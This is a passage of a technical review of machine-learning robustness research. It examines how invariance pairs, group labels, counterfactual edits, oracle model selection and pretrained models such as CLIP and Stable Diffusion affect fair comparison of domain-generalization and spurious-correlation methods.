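| ColoredMNIST | Fishr | Environment labels | 68.8% |
| ColoredMNIST | IRM | Environment labels | 66.9% |
| Waterbirds-100 | IPG | 124 pairs | 86.3% |
| Waterbirds-100 | GALS | Language descriptions | 56.7% |
| CelebA | IPG | 1,208 pairs | 74.7% |
| CelebA | JTT | None | 81.1% |
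| CelebA | Group DRO | Group labels | 88.9% |

In the February 2025 preprint, Surner and colleagues warned that the ColoredMNIST comparison "may not be entirely fair" because IRM and Fishr do not have the pairs. The accepted version omits that sentence. It still explains which labels the other methods need, but presents this as an advantage of IPG.

The warning was justified, but IRM and Fishr also use extra information, because they train with environment labels that IPG's updates do not need. IPG's 4-point lead over Fishr therefore can't be attributed to the algorithm alone. The lead also depends on the number of pairs. IPG scored 71.2% with 124 pairs, but with 40 pairs it scored 67.6%, slightly less than Fishr.

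IPG's score is very close to the 73.1% that ERM reaches when trained on grey images, so on this dataset IPG seems to get nearly all the benefit of knowing that colour is irrelevant.

### Other information behind the IPG scores

IPG used extra information besides the pairs. On ColoredMNIST, Surner and colleagues chose the hyperparameters on images set aside from the test environment. This is oracle selection, because the validation images have the same reversed colour correlation as the final test images. Surner and colleagues describe the separate set as a way to prevent data leakage, and it does keep the final test images out of the tuning. The search had 100 trials, five times as many as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow for oracle selection in DomainBed.

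IPG's accuracy depends heavily on tuning, ranging from 14.5% to 68.9% across nine combinations of α and τ on ColoredMNIST. Surner and colleagues suggest starting with α = 0.1 and τ = 0 on a new dataset, which would reduce the need for data that resembles the test data. A developer could also hold back some pairs and reject any model that treats the two examples in a pair differently, although a model that always predicts the same class would pass that check.

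Surner and colleagues used validation group labels to select models for Waterbirds-100 and CelebA. For CelebA, they also needed group labels to make the pairs. They sampled 1,300 training images from each of the four groups, equal to 94% of the number of blond men in the training set. They then changed each person's gender with an image editor, using prompts that depended on the group, and discarded failed edits. As a result, the pairs contain a much larger share of blond men than the training data. The term that keeps classes apart also uses the pairs' hair-colour labels.

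The CelebA result is also hard to interpret because the other methods' scores come from their original papers. In the table by Surner and colleagues, IPG scores 26.9 points higher than ERM's 47.8%, but they trained IPG with a loss that gives more weight to the rarer class. ERM reached about 67% with balanced classes in experiments by LaBonte and colleagues. In experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, it reached 79.7%, which is higher than IPG's score with pairs.

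In Waterbirds-100, swapping the background of a training image puts a waterbird on land or a landbird on water, so each of the 124 pairs contains an image from a group that the training set lacks. GALS had no such images. Surner and colleagues did not report a baseline that trains ERM or group DRO with the 124 edited images as ordinary labelled examples, so it is unclear how much of the 29.6-point lead over GALS comes from the images alone.

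### The same pairs with a simpler algorithm

Surner and colleagues did test whether a simpler algorithm could use their pairs. They added the matching loss L_A to the ordinary loss, without rescaling the updates:

| Method | ColoredMNIST | Waterbirds-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, no pairs | 16.1% | 37.9% | 47.8% |
| Plain sum of losses, with pairs | 10.2% | 33.1% | 72.2% |
| IPG, with pairs | 72.8% | 86.3% | 74.7% |

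On ColoredMNIST and Waterbirds-100, the plain sum did worse than ERM without pairs, so having the pairs was not enough. On CelebA, the plain sum came within 2.5 points of IPG, and the standard deviations were 5 points or more, so the algorithm appears to have contributed little there.

However, the plain sum is a weak reference method. It leaves out the term that separates the classes, and Surner and colleagues do not describe tuning the weight of the matching loss, which might have worked much better with a larger weight. The threshold on disagreement was not the reason for IPG's success either, because the search chose τ = 0 for ColoredMNIST and Waterbirds-100, and at that setting IPG always rescales the ordinary update.

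A further experiment varied the quality of the pairs on ColoredMNIST. Perfect pairs show one digit in two colours. In the "closest" version, the two images are different digits that a model trained on grey images treats as similar. In the "random" version, they are any two images of the same digit, such as two sevens.

| Pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 72.8% |
| Closest | 67.2% |
| Random | 62.6% |

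With the closest pairs, IPG performs as well as IRM and worse than Fishr. Finding those pairs also required extra information, because the search used a model trained on grey images, which already ignores colour. Even the random pairs require knowing which digit each image shows, which can't be determined from the class label.

### Giving every method the same pairs

In their October 2026 experiments, Bai and colleagues gave the same pairs to two competing algorithms, a consistency penalty and GRIT. They ran each of eight training objectives, including ERM, IRM and group DRO, without pairs, with the penalty on the pairs, and with GRIT. All versions trained only a linear classifier on the same frozen features from CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions. They searched four values of the main hyperparameter for the penalty and four for GRIT.

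The datasets are variants of two familiar ones, and the suffix "-INV" means that invariance pairs are available. ColoredMNIST-INV has 256 pairs that show the same digit in both colours. Waterbirds-INV has 240 pairs that show the same bird on land and on water.

According to an appendix on information access, Bai and colleagues built Waterbirds-INV by copying images of 184 landbirds on land and 56 waterbirds on water and giving each copy the opposite background. These 240 copies replaced the original images of landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, so the training set kept its size of 4,795 and its group counts. Every method trained on both images of all 240 pairs. The only extra information given to the penalty and GRIT was which images belong together. This removes the problem with Waterbirds-100, where only IPG had images of the missing groups.

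ColoredMNIST-INV is less strict. The recoloured images are not part of the labelled training data, so the pair methods have both additional images and the links between them. A gain on this dataset therefore reflects the value of the additional images as well as the links.

In the results below, SD penalizes large class scores, RDM matches the distribution of losses across environments, and LISA trains on mixtures of examples. The Waterbirds-INV figures are worst-group accuracies.

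| Objective | Extra labels in training | ColoredMNIST-INV: no pairs | Penalty | GRIT | Waterbirds-INV: no pairs | Penalty | GRIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 17.02% | 57.16% | 67.89% | 52.69% | 66.84% | 70.09% |
| SD | None | 17.02% | 56.68% | 67.77% | 52.06% | 66.82% | 70.09% |
| RDM | Environment | 39.95% | 59.55% | 67.60% | 52.80% | 78.59% | 76.29% |
| IRM | Environment | 59.89% | 61.28% | 70.27% | 47.78% | 77.86% | 78.78% |
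| VREx | Environment | 54.83% | 59.98% | 68.20% | 48.27% | 78.09% | 80.99% |
| Fishr | Environment | 65.28% | 65.33% | 68.91% | 47.16% | 76.72% | 80.84% |
| Group DRO | Group | 30.90% | 61.51% | 68.01% | 79.83% | 81.66% | 81.91% |
| LISA | Group | 36.68% | 61.62% | 67.80% | 79.65% | 80.77% | 82.30% |

GRIT scored higher than the penalty in 15 of 16 cases. Comparisons within a row are fair because the labels, images and features stay the same, except for the added images in ColoredMNIST-INV. Bai and colleagues caution that supervision is not identical across rows. For example, the "groups" in ColoredMNIST-INV are defined by class label and training environment, not colour.

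Model selection also gave all the methods some information in common. On Waterbirds-INV, they used validation group labels. On ColoredMNIST-INV, Bai and colleagues selected models by their lowest accuracy across three validation environments, in which colour disagreed with the label 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. A perfect colour rule would score 70% in the third environment, below the 75% of a perfect shape rule. With only the first two environments, the colour rule would have the higher minimum accuracy, 80%. The third environment therefore differs from the training data just enough for selection to favour shape, although the correlation between colour and label does not reverse there.

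### Splitting a gain between pairs and algorithm

With these results, a reader can divide GRIT's advantage over a method without pairs into two parts:

total gain = (S_ref − S₀) + (S_new − S_ref)

S₀ is the score without pairs, S_ref the score of a simple reference method that uses them, and S_new the score of the new method with the same pairs. For ERM on Waterbirds-INV, with the consistency penalty as the reference:

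| Step | Worst-group accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| ERM without pairs | 52.69% | |
| ERM with the penalty | 66.84% | +14.15 points |
| ERM with GRIT | 70.09% | +3.25 points |

Using the pairs in even a simple way accounts for 14.15 of the 17.40 points gained, and the better algorithm accounts for the other 3.25. If the table had only its first and last rows, GRIT's algorithm would appear to contribute more than five times as much as it does. The 3.25-point gain is large compared with the variation between the ten training runs, but all ten used the same 240 pairs, so another set could give a different result.

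This split depends on the reference method. With RDM on Waterbirds-INV, the penalty gains 25.79 points and GRIT then loses 2.30, leaving a gain of 23.49. The penalty makes better use of the pairs in that row, so neither gain measures their absolute value. With Fishr on ColoredMNIST-INV, the penalty gains only 0.05 points from the pairs, but GRIT gains 3.63, so the penalty's small gain doesn't show that the pairs are uninformative.

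The first part is therefore a minimum estimate of what the pairs can contribute, and a poor reference method makes it too low. In an extreme case, the plain sum of losses in the IPG experiments was 5.9 points worse on ColoredMNIST than ERM without pairs, so this calculation would attribute more than the entire gain to the algorithm. With the tuned penalty of Bai and colleagues as the reference, the calculation attributes to the pairs 40.14 of the 50.87 points that GRIT adds to ERM on ColoredMNIST-INV. The two studies used different networks, but much of the contrast probably comes from the reference method. Researchers who propose a new algorithm should choose a strong reference and tune it as carefully as the new method.

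GRIT's algorithm also can't be measured without pairs, because without them it has no directions to remove and is the same as ERM. The 3.25 points measure only the difference between two ways of using pairs.

The value of pairs also depends on what other information a method has. Group DRO, which uses group labels, scored 79.83% on Waterbirds-INV, and GRIT added only 2.08 points. GRIT's advantage over the penalty there was 0.25 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.44 to 0.95. VREx, which uses environment labels, scored 4.42 points less than ERM without pairs but 10.90 points more when both used GRIT. Pairs seem to partly substitute for group labels here, but they help more when a method also has environment labels.

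### Number and noise

Bai and colleagues also derived a bound on how much GRIT loses by having a limited number of noisy pairs. The part that depends on the pairs is proportional to

(σ/√g + σ²/g) √(h/k) + (σ²/g)(h/k)

where k is the number of pairs, σ is the size of the noise and g is the strength of the pairs' signal in the weakest direction that the model should ignore. The term h = d + log(1/η) grows with the number of features d and with the required confidence 1 − η. When k is large, four times as many pairs roughly halve the expression. Halving the noise also at least halves it. But if the pairs hardly vary in one of the spurious directions, g is close to zero and the bound becomes useless. The full bound also includes the loss of the best classifier that uses only stable features, and a term for changes in those features between training and test.

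They checked these relationships on CueMNIST, a set of digits with two colour cues that agree with the label 95% of the time in training and always disagree at test time. Each image has 96 features, and they added a known amount of noise to the pair differences. With σ = 0.1, g = 1 and 95% confidence, the expression falls from 0.072 at 256 pairs to 0.017 at 4,096. GRIT's measured error in estimating the two spurious directions fell from 0.064 to 0.016, on a scale where 1 means missing a direction completely. The theorem has unspecified constants, so the similar sizes are partly a coincidence, but the rate of decline agrees with the theorem.

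The number of pairs also changes which algorithm is better:

| Pairs | Penalty | GRIT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 63.83% | 60.45% | −3.38 points |
| 256 | 71.58% | 75.86% | +4.28 points |
| 4,096 | 71.40% | 79.97% | +8.57 points |

A classifier with the true spurious directions removed scored 80.31%, so GRIT with 4,096 pairs is almost as good as possible. The penalty hardly improves after 256 pairs, as its effect on useful weights would suggest. With 256 noisier pairs (σ = 0.3), the penalty did better than GRIT, scoring 39.14% against 35.94%. A paper that tests only one number of pairs could therefore find either algorithm better.

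Two features of this experiment favour GRIT. Bai and colleagues gave GRIT the correct number of directions to remove, but chose the penalty's strength using validation data. In nine of ten repetitions with 4,096 pairs, the best penalty was the strongest one they tried, so even stronger penalties might have scored better.

### Coverage

If none of the pairs changes a spurious attribute, adding more pairs of the same kind cannot correct for it. In a version of the CueMNIST experiment where the 256 pairs changed only one of the two colour cues, GRIT's accuracy was 0.02%. The classifier could still use the other cue, which pointed to the wrong label in every test image.

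UrbanCars is a more realistic example. The task is to tell city cars from country cars, and both the background and an object beside the car match the label in 95% of the training images. Bai and colleagues kept the total at 256 pairs but varied how many changed the background and how many changed the object. They trained on CLIP features again and selected models by worst-group validation accuracy.

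| Pairs that change the background | Pairs that change the object | ERM, no pairs | Penalty | GRIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0 | 20.4% | 52.9% | 56.7% |
| 128 | 128 | 20.4% | 68.3% | 71.9% |
| 0 | 256 | 20.4% | 42.6% | 43.8% |

The mixture of pairs matters much more than the algorithm. GRIT's worst-group accuracy varies by 28 points across mixtures, while its lead over the penalty never exceeds 3.8 points. Two papers could therefore both report "256 pairs" even though their methods received very different information.

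Pairs that address one spurious attribute can make a model more dependent on another. Pairs that changed the background raised accuracy from 45.4% to 88.5% when only the background was misleading, but lowered it from 76.0% to 68.4% when only the object was misleading. Someone who tested the model only on new backgrounds would see the large improvement but not the drop.

The benefit of mixing pairs also depends on labels in the validation set. When Bai and colleagues weighted the validation groups by their frequency in training, GRIT scored 51.7% with the mixture and 49.3% with background pairs alone, so the advantage fell from 15.2 points to 2.4.

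The selection rule also affects how much of the gain comes from the pairs and how much from the algorithm. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair and worst-group selection, the penalty accounts for 47.9 of GRIT's 51.5-point gain over ERM. With frequency-weighted selection, it accounts for 14.6 of 36.4 points, and for only 2.5 of 24.3 if ERM uses the same learning rate and weight decay as GRIT. Frequency-weighted selection usually chose the weakest penalty, because a strong one has little benefit on the common groups. The pairs were the same under both rules, but the penalty could work well only with a selection rule that gave enough weight to the rare groups.

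### Counterfactual data that misleads

Invariance pairs, which identify something a model should ignore, are one type of counterfactual data. Such data show how an example would look if something about it were different. Another type identifies something that matters by changing the label. In counterfactually augmented data for text, annotators make the smallest edit that changes the correct answer. Given a description of children eating pizza, they might change "the children are eating" to "the children are drinking", which doesn't follow from the description.

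A model trained on label-changing edits may treat everything the annotators left alone as irrelevant. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, first showed this in a linear model. If two sets of features are reliable but annotators edit only one, the unedited set stays the same when the label changes, just as spurious features do. Under some simplifying assumptions, the edited data produce a worse model than the original data if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the reliable signal, measured by the squared distance between class averages.

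They found the same effect in experiments on whether one sentence follows from another. Each training set had 1,400 examples, either all original or half original and half edited. The training edits only inserted words, but the test sets contained edits of various types.

| Training data | Test: inserted words | Test: replaced words | Test: changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original examples | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
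| Half with inserted words | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |

Training on examples with inserted words helped with new insertions but lowered accuracy on examples with changed negation by more than 14 points. When Joshi and He included more types of edits without increasing the number of examples, accuracy on a different dataset improved. The UrbanCars results also showed that coverage matters.

Edited data can also strengthen a spurious correlation. In the original examples, sentences with words such as "not" were already more likely to be contradictions. The edits strengthened this pattern because annotators often insert a negation to create a contradiction. On examples where a negation word did not signal a contradiction, accuracy fell from 63.3% with original data to 55.7% with edited data.

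Because the training sets were the same size, these results are a fair test of whether edited examples are more useful than unedited ones. Edits helped slightly with BERT, an older pretrained language model (60.2% against 59.7%), but hurt with RoBERTa, which was pretrained more extensively (70.0% against 73.8%). The edits helped only when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples. Joshi and He also cite research finding that edited and unedited examples cost about the same, so savings would not make up for the worse results.

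Edits that keep the label the same can fail too, even when an annotator makes no obvious mistake. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, give the example of predicting whether a product review is helpful, regardless of whether the reviewer liked the product. In their example, 90% of reviewers are straightforward and 10% are sarcastic:

| Reviewer | Likes the product | Dislikes the product |
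|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | Positive tone | Negative tone |
| Sarcastic | Neutral tone | Positive tone |

An annotator sees a positive review and has to write what the reviewer would have written with the opposite opinion. The annotator assumes the most likely case, that the reviewer sincerely likes the product, and writes a negative version. If the reviewer was sarcastic, the correct version would have a neutral tone. Since every annotator makes the same reasonable guess, no pair links a positive review to a neutral one, and a model can satisfy all the pairs while still treating positive and neutral reviews differently.

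Mouli and colleagues prove that pairs based on the most likely interpretation never impose a stronger invariance than the intended one, but can impose a weaker one. The argument is theoretical, so it does not show how often this happens in real datasets. To address the problem, they propose having annotators consider every likely interpretation, or sampling interpretations according to their probability. In the review example, considering every likely interpretation means writing both a negative and a neutral version of each positive review, which doubles the number of edits.

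## Information carried in by pretrained models and generators

Group labels and edited images can come from pretrained models instead of annotators. One model can label the background of every photograph in a dataset, and an image generator can put a waterbird in a forest, much as an image editor produced IPG's CelebA pairs. A method that uses these models may need no extra human labels, but it uses what they learned from millions of other images and captions. A developer can also add knowledge of the test data without a pretrained model, by choosing the right image transformations.

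### Augmentations that match the test shift

On Rotated MNIST, a developer who randomly rotates the training digits more or less recreates the test environment. In *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (2021), training and test images were both rotated to any angle. Plain training on the rotated images did very well, and none of the paper's additional penalties improved on it, so the test no longer distinguished between the algorithms.

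Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz exclude rotation for this reason, but they consider prior knowledge sensible where the environments come from natural processes. On those datasets they train every algorithm with random crops, flips, colour changes and occasional conversion to grey. Some of these augmentations probably help with a shift from photographs to sketches. Every algorithm gets them, so they don't distort comparisons within DomainBed, but they can distort comparisons with scores from papers that used other augmentations.

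The effect can be very large. *On the inductive biases of deep domain adaptation* (2021) used DANN to transfer from MNIST digits to photographs of house numbers. DANN learns features that a second network can't use to identify the environment. Randomly recolouring the digits and backgrounds raised accuracy from 15% to 60%.

A developer can choose augmentations without looking at the test environment. *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (2020) describes a procedure for picking the augmentation that makes it hardest for a classifier to tell the training environments apart. On Rotated MNIST, it picked rotation every time, and accuracy was similar at all four test angles. The procedure used environment labels instead of the developer's knowledge of the test shift, but someone still had to include rotation among the candidates.

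### Test information in ImageNet weights

Most domain generalization experiments start from a network already trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled images. When the test environment also consists of photographs, the network has seen similar images with similar labels. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined how much this matters by training the same pretrained network in two ways. Linear probing trains only the last layer, so it relies heavily on the pretrained features. Fine-tuning trains the whole network and makes more use of the training environments.

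The table lists seven test environments from two datasets, OfficeHome and PACS. The last column gives each environment's Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) from ImageNet, which is smaller when the two sets of images have more similar features.

| Test environment | Linear probing | Fine-tuning | Distance from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome, photographs | 79.7% | 75.7% | 57.0 |
| OfficeHome, art | 64.0% | 61.1% | 62.2 |
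| OfficeHome, product images | 77.7% | 73.9% | 78.3 |
| OfficeHome, clip art | 50.3% | 51.1% | 92.3 |
| PACS, art | 71.8% | 86.1% | 128.1 |
| PACS, cartoons | 53.8% | 80.4% | 148.5 |
| PACS, sketches | 45.9% | 77.1% | 209.7 |

Linear probing wins on the three environments closest to ImageNet and loses by a growing margin on the others. On those first three, learning more from the training environments lowered the model's test accuracy. Yu and colleagues conclude that the pretrained weights account for most of the accuracy in many such settings, so an algorithm can rank higher by preserving those weights instead of generalizing from its training data.

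Yu and colleagues recommend starting from random weights or from self-supervised pretraining, which uses images without their labels. Random weights are the safest choice, but among the usual datasets only DomainNet and NICO++ are large enough to train on from scratch. With self-supervised weights, linear probing no longer beat fine-tuning. On OfficeHome with MoCo-v2 weights, linear probing scored 43.4% and fine-tuning scored 57.3%. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign of less leakage, but the evidence is weak because self-supervised features may just be harder for a single layer to use. With SimCLR, another self-supervised method, linear probing reached only 11.8%.

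Their second recommendation is to test each trained model on several environments. Under the usual protocol, researchers choose hyperparameters separately for each test environment, which lets oracle selection help the most. Requiring one choice for three test environments reduced the oracle's advantage over ordinary validation from 1.26 points to 0.72 on one half of NICO++ and from 0.49 to 0.10 on the other. On DomainNet it fell from 0.82 to 0.53 and from 0.07 to 0.04. These amounts are small compared with the 15.7 points that IRM gained from oracle selection on ColoredMNIST, so the benefit of this rule depends a lot on the dataset.

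Yu and colleagues then ranked ten algorithms under the old protocol and under a new one. The new protocol used self-supervised weights and, where the dataset had enough environments, two test environments at a time. The table shows six of the algorithms, with their average accuracy over five datasets. SWAD averages a network's weights over part of training, and ViT is a more recent architecture than ResNet-50.

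| Algorithm | Old protocol, ResNet-50 | New protocol, ResNet-50 | New protocol, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 1st (72.9%) | 1st (69.0%) | 1st (73.8%) |
| CORAL | 2nd (70.9%) | 3rd (67.8%) | 3rd (71.9%) |
| Fishr | 3rd (70.2%) | 8th (65.4%) | 6th (71.8%) |
| SagNet | 4th (70.2%) | 9th (65.2%) | 9th (71.2%) |
| ERM | 6th (69.6%) | 6th (65.7%) | 5th (71.8%) |
| RSC | 7th (69.0%) | 2nd (67.9%) | 2nd (72.0%) |

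Fishr and SagNet lost their lead over ERM, while RSC moved from below ERM to second place. These changes are smaller than they look, since the algorithms in second to seventh place in the last column are within 0.4 points of each other. The new protocol also halved the number of hyperparameter trials, so pretraining may not explain every change.

Yu and colleagues also compared the rankings with one obtained by training from scratch. The rank correlation was 0.26 for the old protocol, and 0.58 and 0.60 for the two new ones. This supports their recommendation only weakly, because with ten algorithms a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level.

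### CLIP trained without drawings

Starting from CLIP makes the problem harder to see, because its training images come from all over the web. Researchers have often taken CLIP's good performance on sketches, paintings and other renditions as evidence that it copes with unfamiliar styles, even though the web is full of such images. An earlier study removed training images that closely resembled the test images and found that CLIP still did well, but at least 6.4% of the remaining images, around 11 million, were renditions.

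Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) removed the style itself. They labelled 19,000 images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and 12,000 from standard test sets as natural, rendition or ambiguous. They used these labels to build classifiers for the whole collection, and kept only predictions above a confidence threshold that gave 98% precision on validation images. This produced LAION-Natural, with about 57 million photographs, and LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million renditions. They also removed images of the wrong style from the test sets, then trained CLIP from scratch on different mixtures of natural images and renditions, keeping the total size the same.

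| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When CLIP was trained without renditions, it lost more than half of its accuracy on them but none on natural images. The amount of data and the training procedure were the same, so the difference must come from which images were in the training set. On most rendition test sets, the model trained on photographs was about 0.4 times as accurate as one trained on a random sample. That ratio hardly changed as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images, so adding photographs alone would probably not close the gap.

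CLIP generalizes to new styles to some extent. Models that had seen more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. The 17.8% may be slightly too high, though, because the imperfect filter probably left some renditions in LAION-Natural.

CLIP's pretraining data includes sketches, so a benchmark that fine-tunes CLIP on photographs and tests it on sketches does not test it on an unseen style.

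### Images that CLIP already matches to their class names

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, looked for a way to separate what fine-tuning adds from what CLIP already knew. CLIP turns images and text into vectors and learns to make matching pairs similar. For an image I and a text T such as "a photo of a dog", the alignment score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors before any fine-tuning:

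AlignmentScore(I, T) = ⟨f_I(I), f_T(T)⟩ / (‖f_I(I)‖ · ‖f_T(T)‖)

This score predicted accuracy after fine-tuning much better than an image's similarity to its closest match in LAION did. Having similar images in the pretraining data seems to matter less than how well CLIP learned to connect them with the right words.

Teterwak and colleagues used the score to divide five DomainBed datasets. They dropped images scoring below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and those above 0.4, which often had the class name written in the picture. They then split the rest at 0.21. All the methods in the table start from the same version of CLIP. MIRO keeps the model's features close to CLIP's, MPA averages weights during training, and CLIPood keeps weights and outputs close to CLIP's. The model in the last row also trained on images from the test environment.

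| Method | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| SWAD | 78.6% | 51.1% |
| MIRO with MPA | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Trained on the test environment too | 91.0% | 75.8% |

CLIPood scores 6.3 points below the model with access to the test environment (last row) on well-aligned images and 18.7 points below it on poorly aligned ones. The contrast is greatest on Terra Incognita, a dataset of wildlife photographs from different locations, where CLIPood scores 19.9% on poorly aligned images and the other model scores 83.2%. So those images are learnable, but fine-tuning on other locations did not teach CLIPood to recognize them.

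Part of the difference between the columns has other causes. Poorly aligned images are harder for every model, including the one in the last row, which drops by 15.2 points. CLIPood drops by 27.6, which leaves about 12 points that general difficulty doesn't explain. Teterwak and colleagues also set the threshold where accuracy began to rise, which tends to widen the gap. CLIPood still beats ERM by 10.1 points on the poorly aligned images, not much less than its 13.6-point lead on the others, so newer methods do more than reproduce what CLIP already classified well. Some of this gain may still come from CLIP's features.

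### Group labels from language and vision-language models

CLIP can also supply the labels that earlier methods got from annotators. *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025) infers labels for the spurious attribute from a vision-language model's text representations, then uses them to train a more robust prompt. No person labels the images, but the developer still has to know which attribute to label.

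Text descriptions can help without producing group labels. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) breaks CLIP's image features into 50 concepts, uses descriptions of the target and the background to identify the spurious ones, and removes them. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6% over CLIP with its original features. Both versions used the same pretrained model, but only the modified one used the descriptions.

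Other methods also try to discover the attribute. *SPELUNKA* (2026) captions each image, uses a language model to extract objects and settings such as "brick wall", and merges synonyms. It then records whether each remaining term applies to each image. *MAVias* (2024) combines an image tagger with a language model to find features that may cause bias. These tools can alert a developer who doesn't suspect a bias. But a list of terms that correlate with the label doesn't show which ones are spurious, as the two worlds of Lin and colleagues showed. The language model or a person has to judge that.

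*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) needs only the class names. It removes the directions that correspond to them from CLIP's image features and trains a classifier on what is left. On Waterbirds, the remaining features contain little information about the bird, so the classifier relies on the background, and its mistakes help identify the minority groups. Of the examples it flagged, 44.3% belonged to the worst group, compared with 24.1% for JTT, and both methods found about 80% of that group. Both methods used the same CLIP network, which makes this a much better comparison than one with JTT's published results, although JTT did not use CLIP's text encoder.

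*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) has no such control. It compares language-guided models with an unguided one on a skewed version of CelebA and reports improvements of 22% for blond men and 70% for non-blond women, two groups absent from training. This comparison shows that the full method improves on an unguided model, but not how much of the improvement any other method with a language model would have achieved.

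### Minority images from a generator

Image generators can supply the rare examples. Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, start with bird images from the training set that an ERM model classifies confidently, which mostly belong to the majority groups. A segmentation model finds the bird in each image from a text prompt. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, then replaces the bird with one of the other class and leaves the background unchanged. The method discards failed edits and retrains the classifier on the original and generated images.

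The developer gives the segmentation model a one-word prompt naming the part of the image that determines the label. Pooled training data can't reveal which part that is. The results table's column for extra information records only group labels, so this method has the same entry as JTT because both use group labels in validation but not in training. It scored 93.0% on Waterbirds and JTT scored 86.7%. The paper describes starting all the classifiers from the same ImageNet weights as a fair comparison, but JTT had neither the segmentation model nor the generator.

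*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) uses no group labels, even for validation. It clusters the images of each class by their CLIP features, adapts Stable Diffusion to generate images from each cluster, and adds more images from the rare clusters to the training set. It then retrains the classifier's last layer on a balanced set of generated images. Luo and colleagues describe SAGE as independent of external models. They seem to mean language models and segmentation tools, since SAGE requires CLIP and Stable Diffusion.

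SAGE ranks first in the paper's main table among methods that use no group labels. On CelebA it scored 85.7%, compared with 78.0% for the runner-up, MaskTune, which uses neither CLIP nor a generator. The comparison with ASPIRE is more even, because ASPIRE uses a language model and image editing. ASPIRE with ordinary training scored 78.7% on Waterbirds and 50.5% on CelebA, while SAGE scored 89.5% and 85.7%.

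CLIP's clusters vary in how much they reveal about the spurious attribute. Luo and colleagues measured purity, the share of images whose attribute is the most common one in their cluster. The second column, calculated from the group counts, is the purity that one cluster per class would have. In MetaShift, the task is to tell cats from dogs and the spurious attribute is the setting, such as a sofa or a bench.

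| Dataset | One cluster per class | CLIP clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 93.7% |
| CelebA | 58.0% | 98.2% |
| MetaShift | 63.2% | 72.5% |

The Waterbirds figure is less impressive than it looks because most birds of each class appear on the same background. On CelebA, CLIP nearly reproduces the gender annotations, so SAGE is free of group labels there only in the sense that no one entered them by hand for this dataset.

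The paper's ablations make it possible to follow the gain step by step:

| Procedure | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| Last layer retrained on real images, balanced by cluster | 80.8% | 69.0% | 67.9% |
| Last layer retrained on generated images instead | 85.9% | 79.5% | 73.4% |
| Generated images in the training set too (full SAGE) | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |

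On CelebA, balancing real images by cluster produces 24.4 of the 41.1 points gained, before the generator supplies any images. Even that gain may not depend on CLIP, because balancing the clusters also makes the class sizes more equal. LaBonte and colleagues reached 74.1% on CelebA by retraining the last layer on class-balanced images. The comparison is rough because the networks differed, but using class-balanced retraining as the baseline would show what the clusters add.

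The generator seems to add something beyond its pretraining. Luo and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 73.2% to 77.5% by adding targeted images. When they instead added the same number of images from Stable Diffusion without adapting it, prompting it with only the class name, accuracy fell to 70.5%.

### Whether pretrained models need accounting

Some researchers see little reason to count any of this as extra information. Anyone can download CLIP or Stable Diffusion, and hardly anyone building a classifier for practical use would start without a pretrained model. Yazdan Parast and colleagues call their method's dependence on such models a minor limitation, since the models keep improving and the method will improve with them. Yu and colleagues accept part of this argument. They say that anyone who wants the best test performance should use the strongest weights available,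 and that training from scratch could make evaluation very different from practice.

They object that if pretraining already covered the test environment, a higher score may reflect the contents of the pretraining data rather than an algorithm's ability to generalize from its training data. The LAION experiments support this most directly, because they changed only the pretraining images. Teterwak and colleagues add that there will always be specialized data on which pretrained models fail, so a ranking based on familiar images may not hold on such data.

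Pretrained models and generators also aren't practical for every task. *MAVias* warns that cloud-hosted models are a poor fit for sensitive data such as medical images and identity documents. Adapting the generator for SAGE took about 128 GPU-hours on CelebA, while retraining a last layer for the same task takes very little computation. On skin-lesion images, which look quite different from most web photographs, SAGE scored 57.8% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. DISC, an older method that doesn't generate images, scored 55.1%, and the difference is within the variation between runs.

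The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a pretrained model's free availability is a good reason to use it but also a reason to give it to the baselines. On Waterbirds, for example, a developer could use CLIP to label the background of every training image and then run group DRO or DFR with those labels. A new method that beats this baseline has made better use of CLIP, whereas a lead over JTT run without CLIP could come from CLIP alone.

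## Labelled and unlabelled methods for interpreting language models

Researchers who interpret language models also compare methods that use different information. Suppose they want to know how a model represents truthfulness. At each layer, the model turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a vector of numbers, called activations. Some methods search the activations using texts labelled true or false, while others use no labels. Papers often list both kinds of method in one table.

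### Finding a concept in the activations

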